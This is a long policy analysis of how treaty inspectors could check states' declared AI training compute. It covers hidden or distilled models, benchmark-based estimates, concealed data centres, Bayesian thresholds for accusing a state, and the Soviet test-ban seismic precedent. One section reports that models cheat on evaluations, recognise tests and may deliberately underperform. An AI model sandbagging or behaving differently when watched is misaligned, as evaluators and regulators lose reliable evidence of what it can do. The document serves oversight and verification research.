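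The remaining $4.5 billion covers experiments, synthetic data and basic research as well as any models that OpenAI trained and never released, and the reports that Epoch relied on don't separate these. If a ninth of it, about $500 million, had gone into one secret model, that run would have cost as much as the final runs of all the released models together, and OpenAI's public models would have looked no different.

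The $500 million figure is uncertain, mainly because of GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that training GPT-4.5 took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It puts the training time at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the lowest value for all three gives $130 million, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion. These extremes are unlikely, but even $1.2 billion would leave most of the research spending unexplained.

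*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs of released models | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
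| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about the cost of training its video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. All the shares measure spending. Final runs usually perform more operations per dollar than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Denain and Wu don't think the remainder conceals large finished models. They think all three companies probably either released their largest models of 2025 or built their unreleased commercial ones with a little extra training on the same base. This judgement is reasonable for companies that need customers, but the accounts don't prove it.

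Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If the money were divided as it was in 2024, about $33 billion would go to work other than serving users and training released models. The real figure could easily be lower, because serving many more users costs more.

### Whether Chinese developers publish their best models

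Chinese developers are known for open weights, so an observer might assume that their published models are their best. K3 fits this assumption, since Moonshot released its weights only eleven days after launch (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). If Denain and Wu are right, MiniMax and Z.ai probably also published their largest models of 2025.

There is little other public evidence either way. The four-month lag that Epoch measured for open-weight models covers only what developers have published, so it would be the same if a Chinese laboratory had a much better model in private use.

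*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when particular kinds of user could run it. An inspector would also want to know when the developer's own staff began using the model. Outsiders cannot discover that date themselves, so they depend on the developer to disclose it, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

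### A small public model made from a large private one

A developer can also keep its best model private and release a smaller one that learned from it. One of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected this to become routine. Companies would train a large base model, withhold it because it was expensive to run and competitors might distil it, and distil it themselves into cheaper models for customers.

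Suppose the state in the invented case trains a private model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to teach a public one trained with 10^25. If the state declares only the public model's training, it leaves out about nine-tenths of the compute. Unlike a model that stays entirely hidden, the private model can leave evidence, because its teaching may make the public model better than 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training would. Observers might notice this, but they would struggle to explain it, since a foreign teacher model or a better training method would have the same effect. If the public model is mediocre, they won't notice anything.

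Knowing how a developer's public and private models are related would help most. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers say whether the models they use internally belong to the same family as their public ones, or are distilled or fine-tuned variants. Because this could reveal a new training run to competitors, the paper suggests telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. OpenAI already says that its mini and nano models are smaller, faster variants of its flagships. But the proposal is for companies reporting on themselves, and a state that wanted to hide a private model could leave it out.

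### A release with some abilities blocked

Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in areas such as cyber security and biology. Mythos is available only to vetted organisations.

This kind of withholding need not interfere much with a compute estimate. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards were triggered. An inspector who used that benchmark would reach almost the same estimate from either version. The inspector would do much worse with a cyber benchmark, for which Anthropic reports 76.3 per cent for Mythos and no figure for Fable. But blocked requests are visible as refusals, so a careful tester can leave those tasks out instead of counting them as failures.

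### Models that underperform on tests

Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. A developer might arrange this, or a model might behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), models have begun to cheat more on evaluations and to recognise when they are being tested. Testers also have less time to notice. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single, usage-limited connection shared with other testers.

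Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities, and looked at the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test without saying so. Inspectors could try this kind of analysis on open weights, but a rival state would be unlikely to give them the access they would need to analyse a closed model. Scher says evaluation methods are not yet robust to models that are aware of being tested, and that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

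Test results therefore give a lower bound on the capability of the model being tested, much as the released models give a lower bound for the whole state. Underperformance usually helps a state that is cheating, because the model looks as if it needed less compute. It could also incriminate an honest state if the foreign models used for comparison underperformed. A domestic model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then match the score of a foreign one trained with 10^26 and appear to have needed just as much.

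Even a perfect test is useless if the state submits the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation on secure hardware that can confirm the code and weights match those in use. They doubt existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government.

### How a withheld model can come to light

Some uses of a withheld model produce results that outsiders can examine. Mathematicians can check OpenAI's 722 manuscripts without access to the model that wrote them, and correct proofs of hard results would show that the model is very capable. But the proofs would be a poor basis for estimating compute, because OpenAI chose what to publish and outsiders cannot tell from a proof how many attempts failed or how much computation it took. A state that wanted to hide such a model could also publish its results under human mathematicians' names.

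Cyber operations can leave traces too. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The people who maintain these programs would probably have noticed so many good reports even if Anthropic had never announced the model. However, Anthropic was trying to get the flaws fixed. An attacker would keep quiet about them, and a victim who discovered the attack would see the flaw it exploited without learning whether a person or a model had found it. (For flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.)

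Sharing a model with customers or partners, or letting staff use it, increases the risk of exposure. The researchers in the study by Field and colleagues said insider leaks and a culture of boasting would make it hard for companies to keep a breakthrough secret. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) says news of Mythos leaked by accident on 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. If this is right, the secret lasted 30 days from the first internal use. The source is a company blog, so the date needs better confirmation.

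Such leaks usually reveal that a model exists, and perhaps that it is impressive, but not how much compute went into it. Leaked weights would be far more informative, because analysts could count the parameters, run their own tests and look for a hardware fingerprint. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that foreign adversaries have good reason to steal internal models. A government that stole one would know much more about the state's training than any outside tester, but might not want to admit how it knew.

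### Hunter Alpha

When an unknown model appears, observers still have to work out who made it. On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. The Reuters story *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, published in The Standard, describes how people came to suspect that DeepSeek was quietly testing its next model.

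They had some grounds for this. Hunter Alpha's page listed a trillion parameters and the ability to handle a million tokens at once, which resembled what local media expected of V4. Chinese outlets had also reported that V4 might launch as early as April. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot described itself as Chinese and said its training data ended in May 2025, the same date DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. It would not name its developer.

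A week after Hunter Alpha appeared, the phone maker Xiaomi said the model was an early internal test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, had previously worked at DeepSeek.

The clues were weak even when taken together, because they could all fit more than one Chinese laboratory working at the same time. An inspector who acted on them would have compared Xiaomi's model with DeepSeek's declared compute, and could have accused DeepSeek over Xiaomi's training run. The mistake would not have affected a judgement about China as a whole, since both companies are Chinese. It would matter more if the candidates came from different countries, especially as a model's description of itself is so unreliable.

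Xiaomi settled the question by claiming the model. A month earlier, Zhipu had also claimed an anonymous model, Pony Alpha, identifying it after five days as part of its GLM-5 system. Both companies were testing products they meant to sell, so they eventually wanted the credit. A developer that had trained a model in breach of a treaty would have no reason to claim it.

### Whether a hidden model is worth having

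One might reply that a developer earns nothing from its best model while hiding it and loses customers to competitors, so it will eventually have to release the model or something made from it. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers cited financial pressure as a reason to expect public release. One of them, a start-up founder, said that secrecy is less likely than people think, because laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

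This is a good argument about companies, and the short delays of recent years support it. It is much weaker for a government, which can pay for a model out of taxes. It also overlooks that a developer can use a model for its own AI research without selling it or letting outsiders see that work. In twelve interviews, researchers said that companies would keep such models internal to avoid helping competitors. In ten, they pointed to a shortage of compute, since chips that are serving customers can't also be used for research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

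Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, gives some idea of how valuable this is today. Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is a large benefit, but people can misjudge their own productivity, and faster staff don't make experiments run faster. Anthropic concluded that the model did not compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in its safety policy, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

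Suppose a hidden model doubled the pace at which a state's laboratories improved their methods. If better methods elsewhere cut the compute needed for a given capability 6-fold in a year, the state's would cut it 36-fold, putting it ahead by a factor of 6. The state could then train a public model with 10^25 FLOP that matched foreign models trained with 6 × 10^25, and declare that run truthfully. Inspectors would find only a method that really worked, as they would if it had come from undeclared experiments.

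Doubling the pace of research is a demanding assumption because experiments also need compute. Scher cites an estimate that developers found around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a capacity that would be very hard to detect. Other ideas need large-scale tests, which would still require chips even with the help of a hidden model.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company's internal use of AI determines which public systems appear later, and when. It finds that current rules often don't make clear where exempt research ends and regulated deployment begins, so a model used constantly for research may fall outside them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their internal computing goes to such models, and publish research benchmark scores for them after every major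 update or every 90 days. A rise in that share could be a sign to a regulator that a company had something valuable it wasn't selling.

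## How much weight a capability surprise can carry in an agreement

If a state released a model that looked too capable for its declared compute, a treaty body would have to decide whether to act. Benchmark estimates, guesses about private methods and allowances for distillation all have large errors. The body would first need to know how far those errors could push the estimated compute above the declared compute even if the declaration was honest.

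### Combining the errors

As an illustration, suppose observers estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, divide by their best guesses for the developer's lead in methods (k) and its help from distillation (d), and compare the result with the declaration. Suppose also that the one-sigma error is a factor of 3 for the benchmark estimate, 3 for the lead in methods and 2 for distillation, so that about two-thirds of the true values lie within that factor either way.

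If the errors are independent, one will often be too high while another is too low, so multiplying the three factors would exaggerate the total. The usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms:

ln s = √((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 1.70

The combined factor s is therefore about 5.5, and two sigma is 5.5², or about 30. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an honest declaration would look at least 30 times too low about 2 per cent of the time, and at least 10 times too low, the gap in the invented case, about 9 per cent of the time.

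These gaps are what remains after allowing for k and d. If the observers' best guesses are 2 for k and 1.5 for d, the benchmark estimate must be 90 times the declared compute for the remaining gap to reach 30.

None of the real cases clearly stands out by this standard. DeepSeek-V3's gap was about elevenfold before allowing for better methods, and the score-based estimate for Kimi K3 was 5 to 11 times the size-based one. GPT-5 came close. The capability index implied that it used 28 times the compute of GPT-4.5, or 106 times with the least favourable Llama slope, although it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. An inspector using that slope would have wrongly flagged OpenAI, which suggests that real errors can be larger than those assumed here.

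The errors may also be correlated. A new recipe such as reasoning training can make the benchmark curve out of date and give its inventor a private lead, and both errors make the model look as if it took more compute to train than it did. In the extreme case, where all three errors are perfectly correlated, the one-sigma factor is 18 and the two-sigma factor is 324.

Measuring just one item more accurately wouldn't help much. Eliminating the uncertainty about distillation, for example, would lower the two-sigma line only from 30 to 22. For a tenfold gap to exceed the line, each of the three errors would have to fall to slightly less than a factor of 2.

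Open weights help much more because they let observers use the parameter rule instead of benchmark scores. If the number of training tokens is uncertain by a factor of 2 at one sigma, a fourfold excess already stands out at two sigma.

### A hidden data centre

Whether a 30-fold line is good enough depends on how much computing a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine this for the Existential Risk Observatory in *How to Catch a GPU*. They measure data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

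A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would usually need rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which would look odd on a building that small. One automated classifier of satellite images reportedly found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a shipping container and has no distinctive exterior.

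Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They use chip production to set a rough upper limit. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. They warn that their detection limit of 10,000 comes from a single study of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

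At 40 per cent utilisation, the smaller of the two hidden sites could perform this many operations in a year:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The larger site could perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the state has declared that none of its runs exceeded 10^25 FLOP, a year-long run at the smaller site would be 12 times that maximum, which is below the 30-fold threshold. A year-long run at the larger site would be about 125 times the maximum, well above the threshold. A more ordinary three-month run at the larger site would be 31 times the maximum, only slightly above the threshold.

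The observers' errors also affect their estimates for states that cheat. On the same assumptions, the model from the year-long run at the smaller site would exceed the threshold about 30 per cent of the time, and the model from the larger site about 80 per cent. Both figures assume that the state releases the model.

How much weight a capability surprise can carry depends heavily on the treaty's compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with outright limits on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

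| Limit (FLOP) | 10,000 hidden chips reach it in | 100,000 hidden chips reach it in | Size of a year-long run, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours | 125 to 1,250 |
| 10^25 | 4 weeks | 3 days | 12 to 125 |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 10 months | 0.12 to 1.2 |

Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, even the largest of these sites could barely break the rule in a year, and the excess wouldn't show in benchmark scores. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a released model from either site would probably stand out. Capability evidence is therefore most useful when the limit is low. But small sites can also break a low limit. A site with a thousand chips could use twelve times 10^24 FLOP in a year. Benchmarks wouldn't reveal an excess that small, and satellites would probably miss the site.

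### From a surprise to a probability

The 2 per cent figure is the chance that an honest declaration would look at least 30 times too low. The chance that a declaration which looks that low is false is a different number, and it depends on what the observers believed beforehand. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of cheating afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if cheating / chance if honest)

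Suppose observers start with a 5 per cent probability that the state is cheating, or odds of 1 to 19. They then see a capability surprise that is three times as likely if the state cheated as if it didn't. The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent, so the state is still probably not cheating.

For a 12-fold gap, the combined error gives a factor of about 3. The table compares an honest state with one that hid a training run of exactly the size the gap suggests. This comparison favours the accuser most, because a run of any other size would fit the evidence less well.

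| Gap after allowances | Times likelier if the state cheated | Probability of cheating, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 14% |
| 30 | 7 | 28% |
| 125 | 56 | 75% |

The last row is the least reliable because it holds only if extreme errors are as rare as the bell curve implies, which the GPT-5 example gives reason to doubt.

Independent evidence can raise these probabilities substantially. If a whistleblower's report is ten times as likely when the state is cheating as when it is not, the report raises the probability of cheating from 14 per cent to 61 per cent. However, the report is not independent evidence if the whistleblower suspects a hidden project only because the new model is so good.

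### The cost of being wrong

If 50 of 1,000 released models came from year-long runs on 10,000 hidden chips and the other 950 came from honest developers, a treaty body with its threshold set at 30 would flag about 15 of the 50 and about 22 of the 950. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch about 28 of the 50 but flag about 84 of the 950. At either threshold, most of the flagged models would come from honest developers.

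A false accusation can do lasting harm. To clear itself, an honest laboratory might have to reveal the method that gave it an advantage. The accused state might restrict access or leave the agreement, and other states would take the next alarm less seriously. A missed violation could leave a rival with a much more capable model than the agreement allows. If a response would stop a real violation, it is worth making when

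p / (1 − p) > cost of responding needlessly / cost of missing a violation

where p is the probability of cheating. At 14 per cent the left side is about one-sixth. A letter asking how the developer trained the model costs far less than a sixth of a missed violation, so the body should send it. A public charge of cheating could easily cost more than that, and at 14 per cent it would usually be a mistake.

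Even a correct alarm may come too late, because observers can't test a model until somebody has trained it. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley of Canada's Western University writes more generally that a verification regime provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

Statistics can't determine how much of this risk a government should accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

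### Soviet nuclear tests and the Nevada curve

The closest precedent for a capability-based accusation comes from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials checked Soviet compliance by estimating the yield of explosions from their seismic waves, using a curve fitted to tests for which they knew both, mainly American ones in Nevada. Inferring training from benchmark scores also means working backwards from an effect to a hidden cause with a curve fitted to known cases.

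Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the upper part of the Nevada curve as

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95

where m is the magnitude of the P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of their energy. The older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits them much better, so an explosion there registers a higher magnitude than an equally large one in Nevada. To use the Nevada curve, analysts had to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude first. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2, and their estimated yield depended heavily on the correction.

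| Correction | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Nevada curve unchanged | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | US government, 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |
| 0.50 | The value that gives exactly the treaty limit | 150 kilotons |

Seismologists had published evidence of this bias in the early 1970s. The government accepted in 1977 that it existed, but Evernden and Marsh say officials chose too small a correction and never explained why. Critics on the other side thought any correction was a political favour to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* criticised the Carter administration for introducing the correction instead of challenging the Soviet Union over tests that had appeared to yield 300 kilotons.

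The accusations grew more formal over time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that Washington had protested over one test at Semipalatinsk, which some measurements put at around 700 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report of seven alleged Soviet arms control violations, including breaches of the test ban, according to Pike and Rich (1984). In December 1985 Reagan found that the Soviet Union "has violated" several other agreements but only that it "has likely violated" the test ban, according to the American Presidency Project's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. Earlier that year, the director of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had repeated to Congress the laboratory's view that there was no evidence of cheating.

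Other evidence could have exposed the faulty calibration. The local rock has little effect on Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. For the same 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected Nevada curve gave yields three to four times as high as Rayleigh waves did. The delay of P waves passing through the rock also implied a correction of about 0.45. Intelligence estimates from non-seismic sources put the newest Soviet warheads at 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction put five large tests from before the limit took effect at 600 to 800 kilotons, but the Soviets had no known warhead of that size.

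Even with the correction of 0.45, the largest later tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the remaining excess probably came from seismological details, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Another article, *Lies that stopped a test ban*, goes further and says the accusations were known to be false when first made. An estimate of 175 kilotons is far too close to the limit to support a charge of cheating, though it doesn't prove compliance. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed the limit.

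Under the treaty, both sides would exchange geological data and the yields of calibration explosions, but only after ratification. The US Senate held back its consent partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields, so the dispute delayed data that could have helped settle it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They placed a cable in the ground near the explosion and calculated the yield from how quickly the shock wave crushed it. This gave seismologists a separate measurement for calibrating their curves.

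Ringdal (1989) compared recordings from the Norwegian seismic array NORSAR with yields the Soviets had supplied for some tests. He found that another type of wave, Lg, could give very accurate yield estimates, and that the P-wave bias differed between two parts of the same test site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for 96 explosions there between 1965 and 1988. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

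### Where the parallel fails

The yields of Soviet nuclear tests were much easier to estimate than training compute is. Before the joint experiment, officials often gave the uncertainty in a Soviet yield as a factor of 2, meaning that the true yield would lie within a factor of 2 of the estimate 95 times out of 100. The comparable factor in the compute calculation is about 30. A bias of 3 to 4 times was enough to cause years of accusations over nuclear tests but would hardly be noticeable in an estimate of training compute.

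The geology of Kazakhstan stayed the same, so a correction to seismic estimates of Soviet test yields that was right in 1976 was still right in 1986. A curve relating benchmark scores to training compute goes out of date as soon as developers find better methods. Two states could hold a joint experiment by training a model with a known amount of compute in a data centre that both could monitor, but the result would apply only to the training methods used in that run. A state could use ordinary methods for the joint run and keep its best ones secret.

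Repeated measurements helped seismologists too. Random errors differ from one explosion to the next, so a state that kept testing above the limit would eventually produce a result that was hard to excuse. But a laboratory's lead in methods can affect all its models in the same way, so testing ten of them may repeat the same error each time.

The most important difference from nuclear testing is that a large underground explosion shakes the ground even if the government wants to keep it secret. A state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity, but experts considered this infeasible above about 10 kilotons. Hiding the result of a training run is much easier, because the state only has to keep the model on its own machines.

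### What the proposals use it for

Proposals for verifying AI agreements give capability evidence a small role. Scher informally ranks twelve mechanisms for monitoring declared organisations by priority, and puts evaluations for unexplained capability gains eleventh. He writes that measured performance can't provide definitive evidence and can "only indicate a need for further investigation", which agrees with the role Erben and colleagues suggest for it in the EU. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, which don't include comparing a model's performance with its declared compute. Baker and colleagues also leave this comparison out of their six main layers of verification. They treat open-source information, which would presumably include published test scores, as a less robust supplement.

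The main methods in these proposals are designed to detect the training itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the entries and work out whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and several smaller sites could train one model together. Baker and colleagues would add devices that record the data passing between chips or the chips' power use, but these devices still need a lot of development. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence could start much sooner.

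Each of these methods has gaps. Chip accounting covers only chips that inspectors know about. Wasil and colleagues note that a state can defend against whistleblowers by keeping a secret project small. A capability surprise could be useful because its errors have different causes from those of the other methods, so it might lead investigators to a project that appears in no chip register and that no employee has reported.

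A state should first respond to a capability surprise by asking about it. According to the reference page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two parties to the test ban agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. A compute agreement could similarly let a state ask how a developer had trained a model, without alleging a violation. If the answer was inadequate, inspectors could request documents. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of AI developers that include interviews, audits of training records and possibly code reviews.

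Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China with a joint technical secretariat that would first compare records of chip use with chip inventories, then request limited on-site access if the evidence suggested a violation. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. He also warns that inspections can reveal military and commercial secrets, so even an honest state has a reason to resist them. Scher points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but that none has ever used this power. If a treaty relied on such inspections to follow up every surprise, governments might be reluctant to request them.

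### What a declaration would have to contain

A declaration that gives only a total, such as "10^25 FLOP", is almost impossible to test. If a model looks too capable for that total, the state can say that its methods are better, that the model learned from a foreign one or that it counts compute differently. To prevent this, the agreement would have to make the state declare its methods, any use of foreign models and how it counts compute before anyone questions the total.

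| Entry in the declaration | What observers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Total compute and the counting rule | Compare it with estimates that count the same operations |
| Active and total parameters, and training tokens including repeats | Recalculate the total, and count the parameters if the weights are open |
| Type and number of chips, their location, and the dates of the run | Compare with chip inventories, power records and any hardware fingerprint |
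| Post-training in both FLOP and chip-hours | Check reasoning training, for which the two measures can differ widely |
| Starting weights and teacher models, with the tokens taken from each | Set the allowance for distillation and look for the provider's records |
| Experiments and abandoned runs, at least as a total | Judge whether the work behind a claimed new method appears in the accounts |
| All finished models, including unreleased ones, with the date of first internal use | Ask about models that no outsider has tested |
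| A cryptographic hash of the final weights | Confirm that the model under test is the declared one |

The state should file these entries before it releases the model. Otherwise it could wait for the test results and then report a token count or a teacher model chosen to explain them. Much of the information is commercially valuable, but the state wouldn't have to publish it. It could give hashes of the sensitive entries to the treaty body and reveal the originals only if a question arose.

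Since a dishonest state could make its own figures agree, inspectors need to check at least one entry against outside records. The chip entry is the best candidate because the manufacturer knows how many chips it made and who bought them. If inspectors can trace those chips to the declared sites, a state that reports a run at a tenth of its true size would also have to explain how it used the other nine-tenths of the chip-hours.
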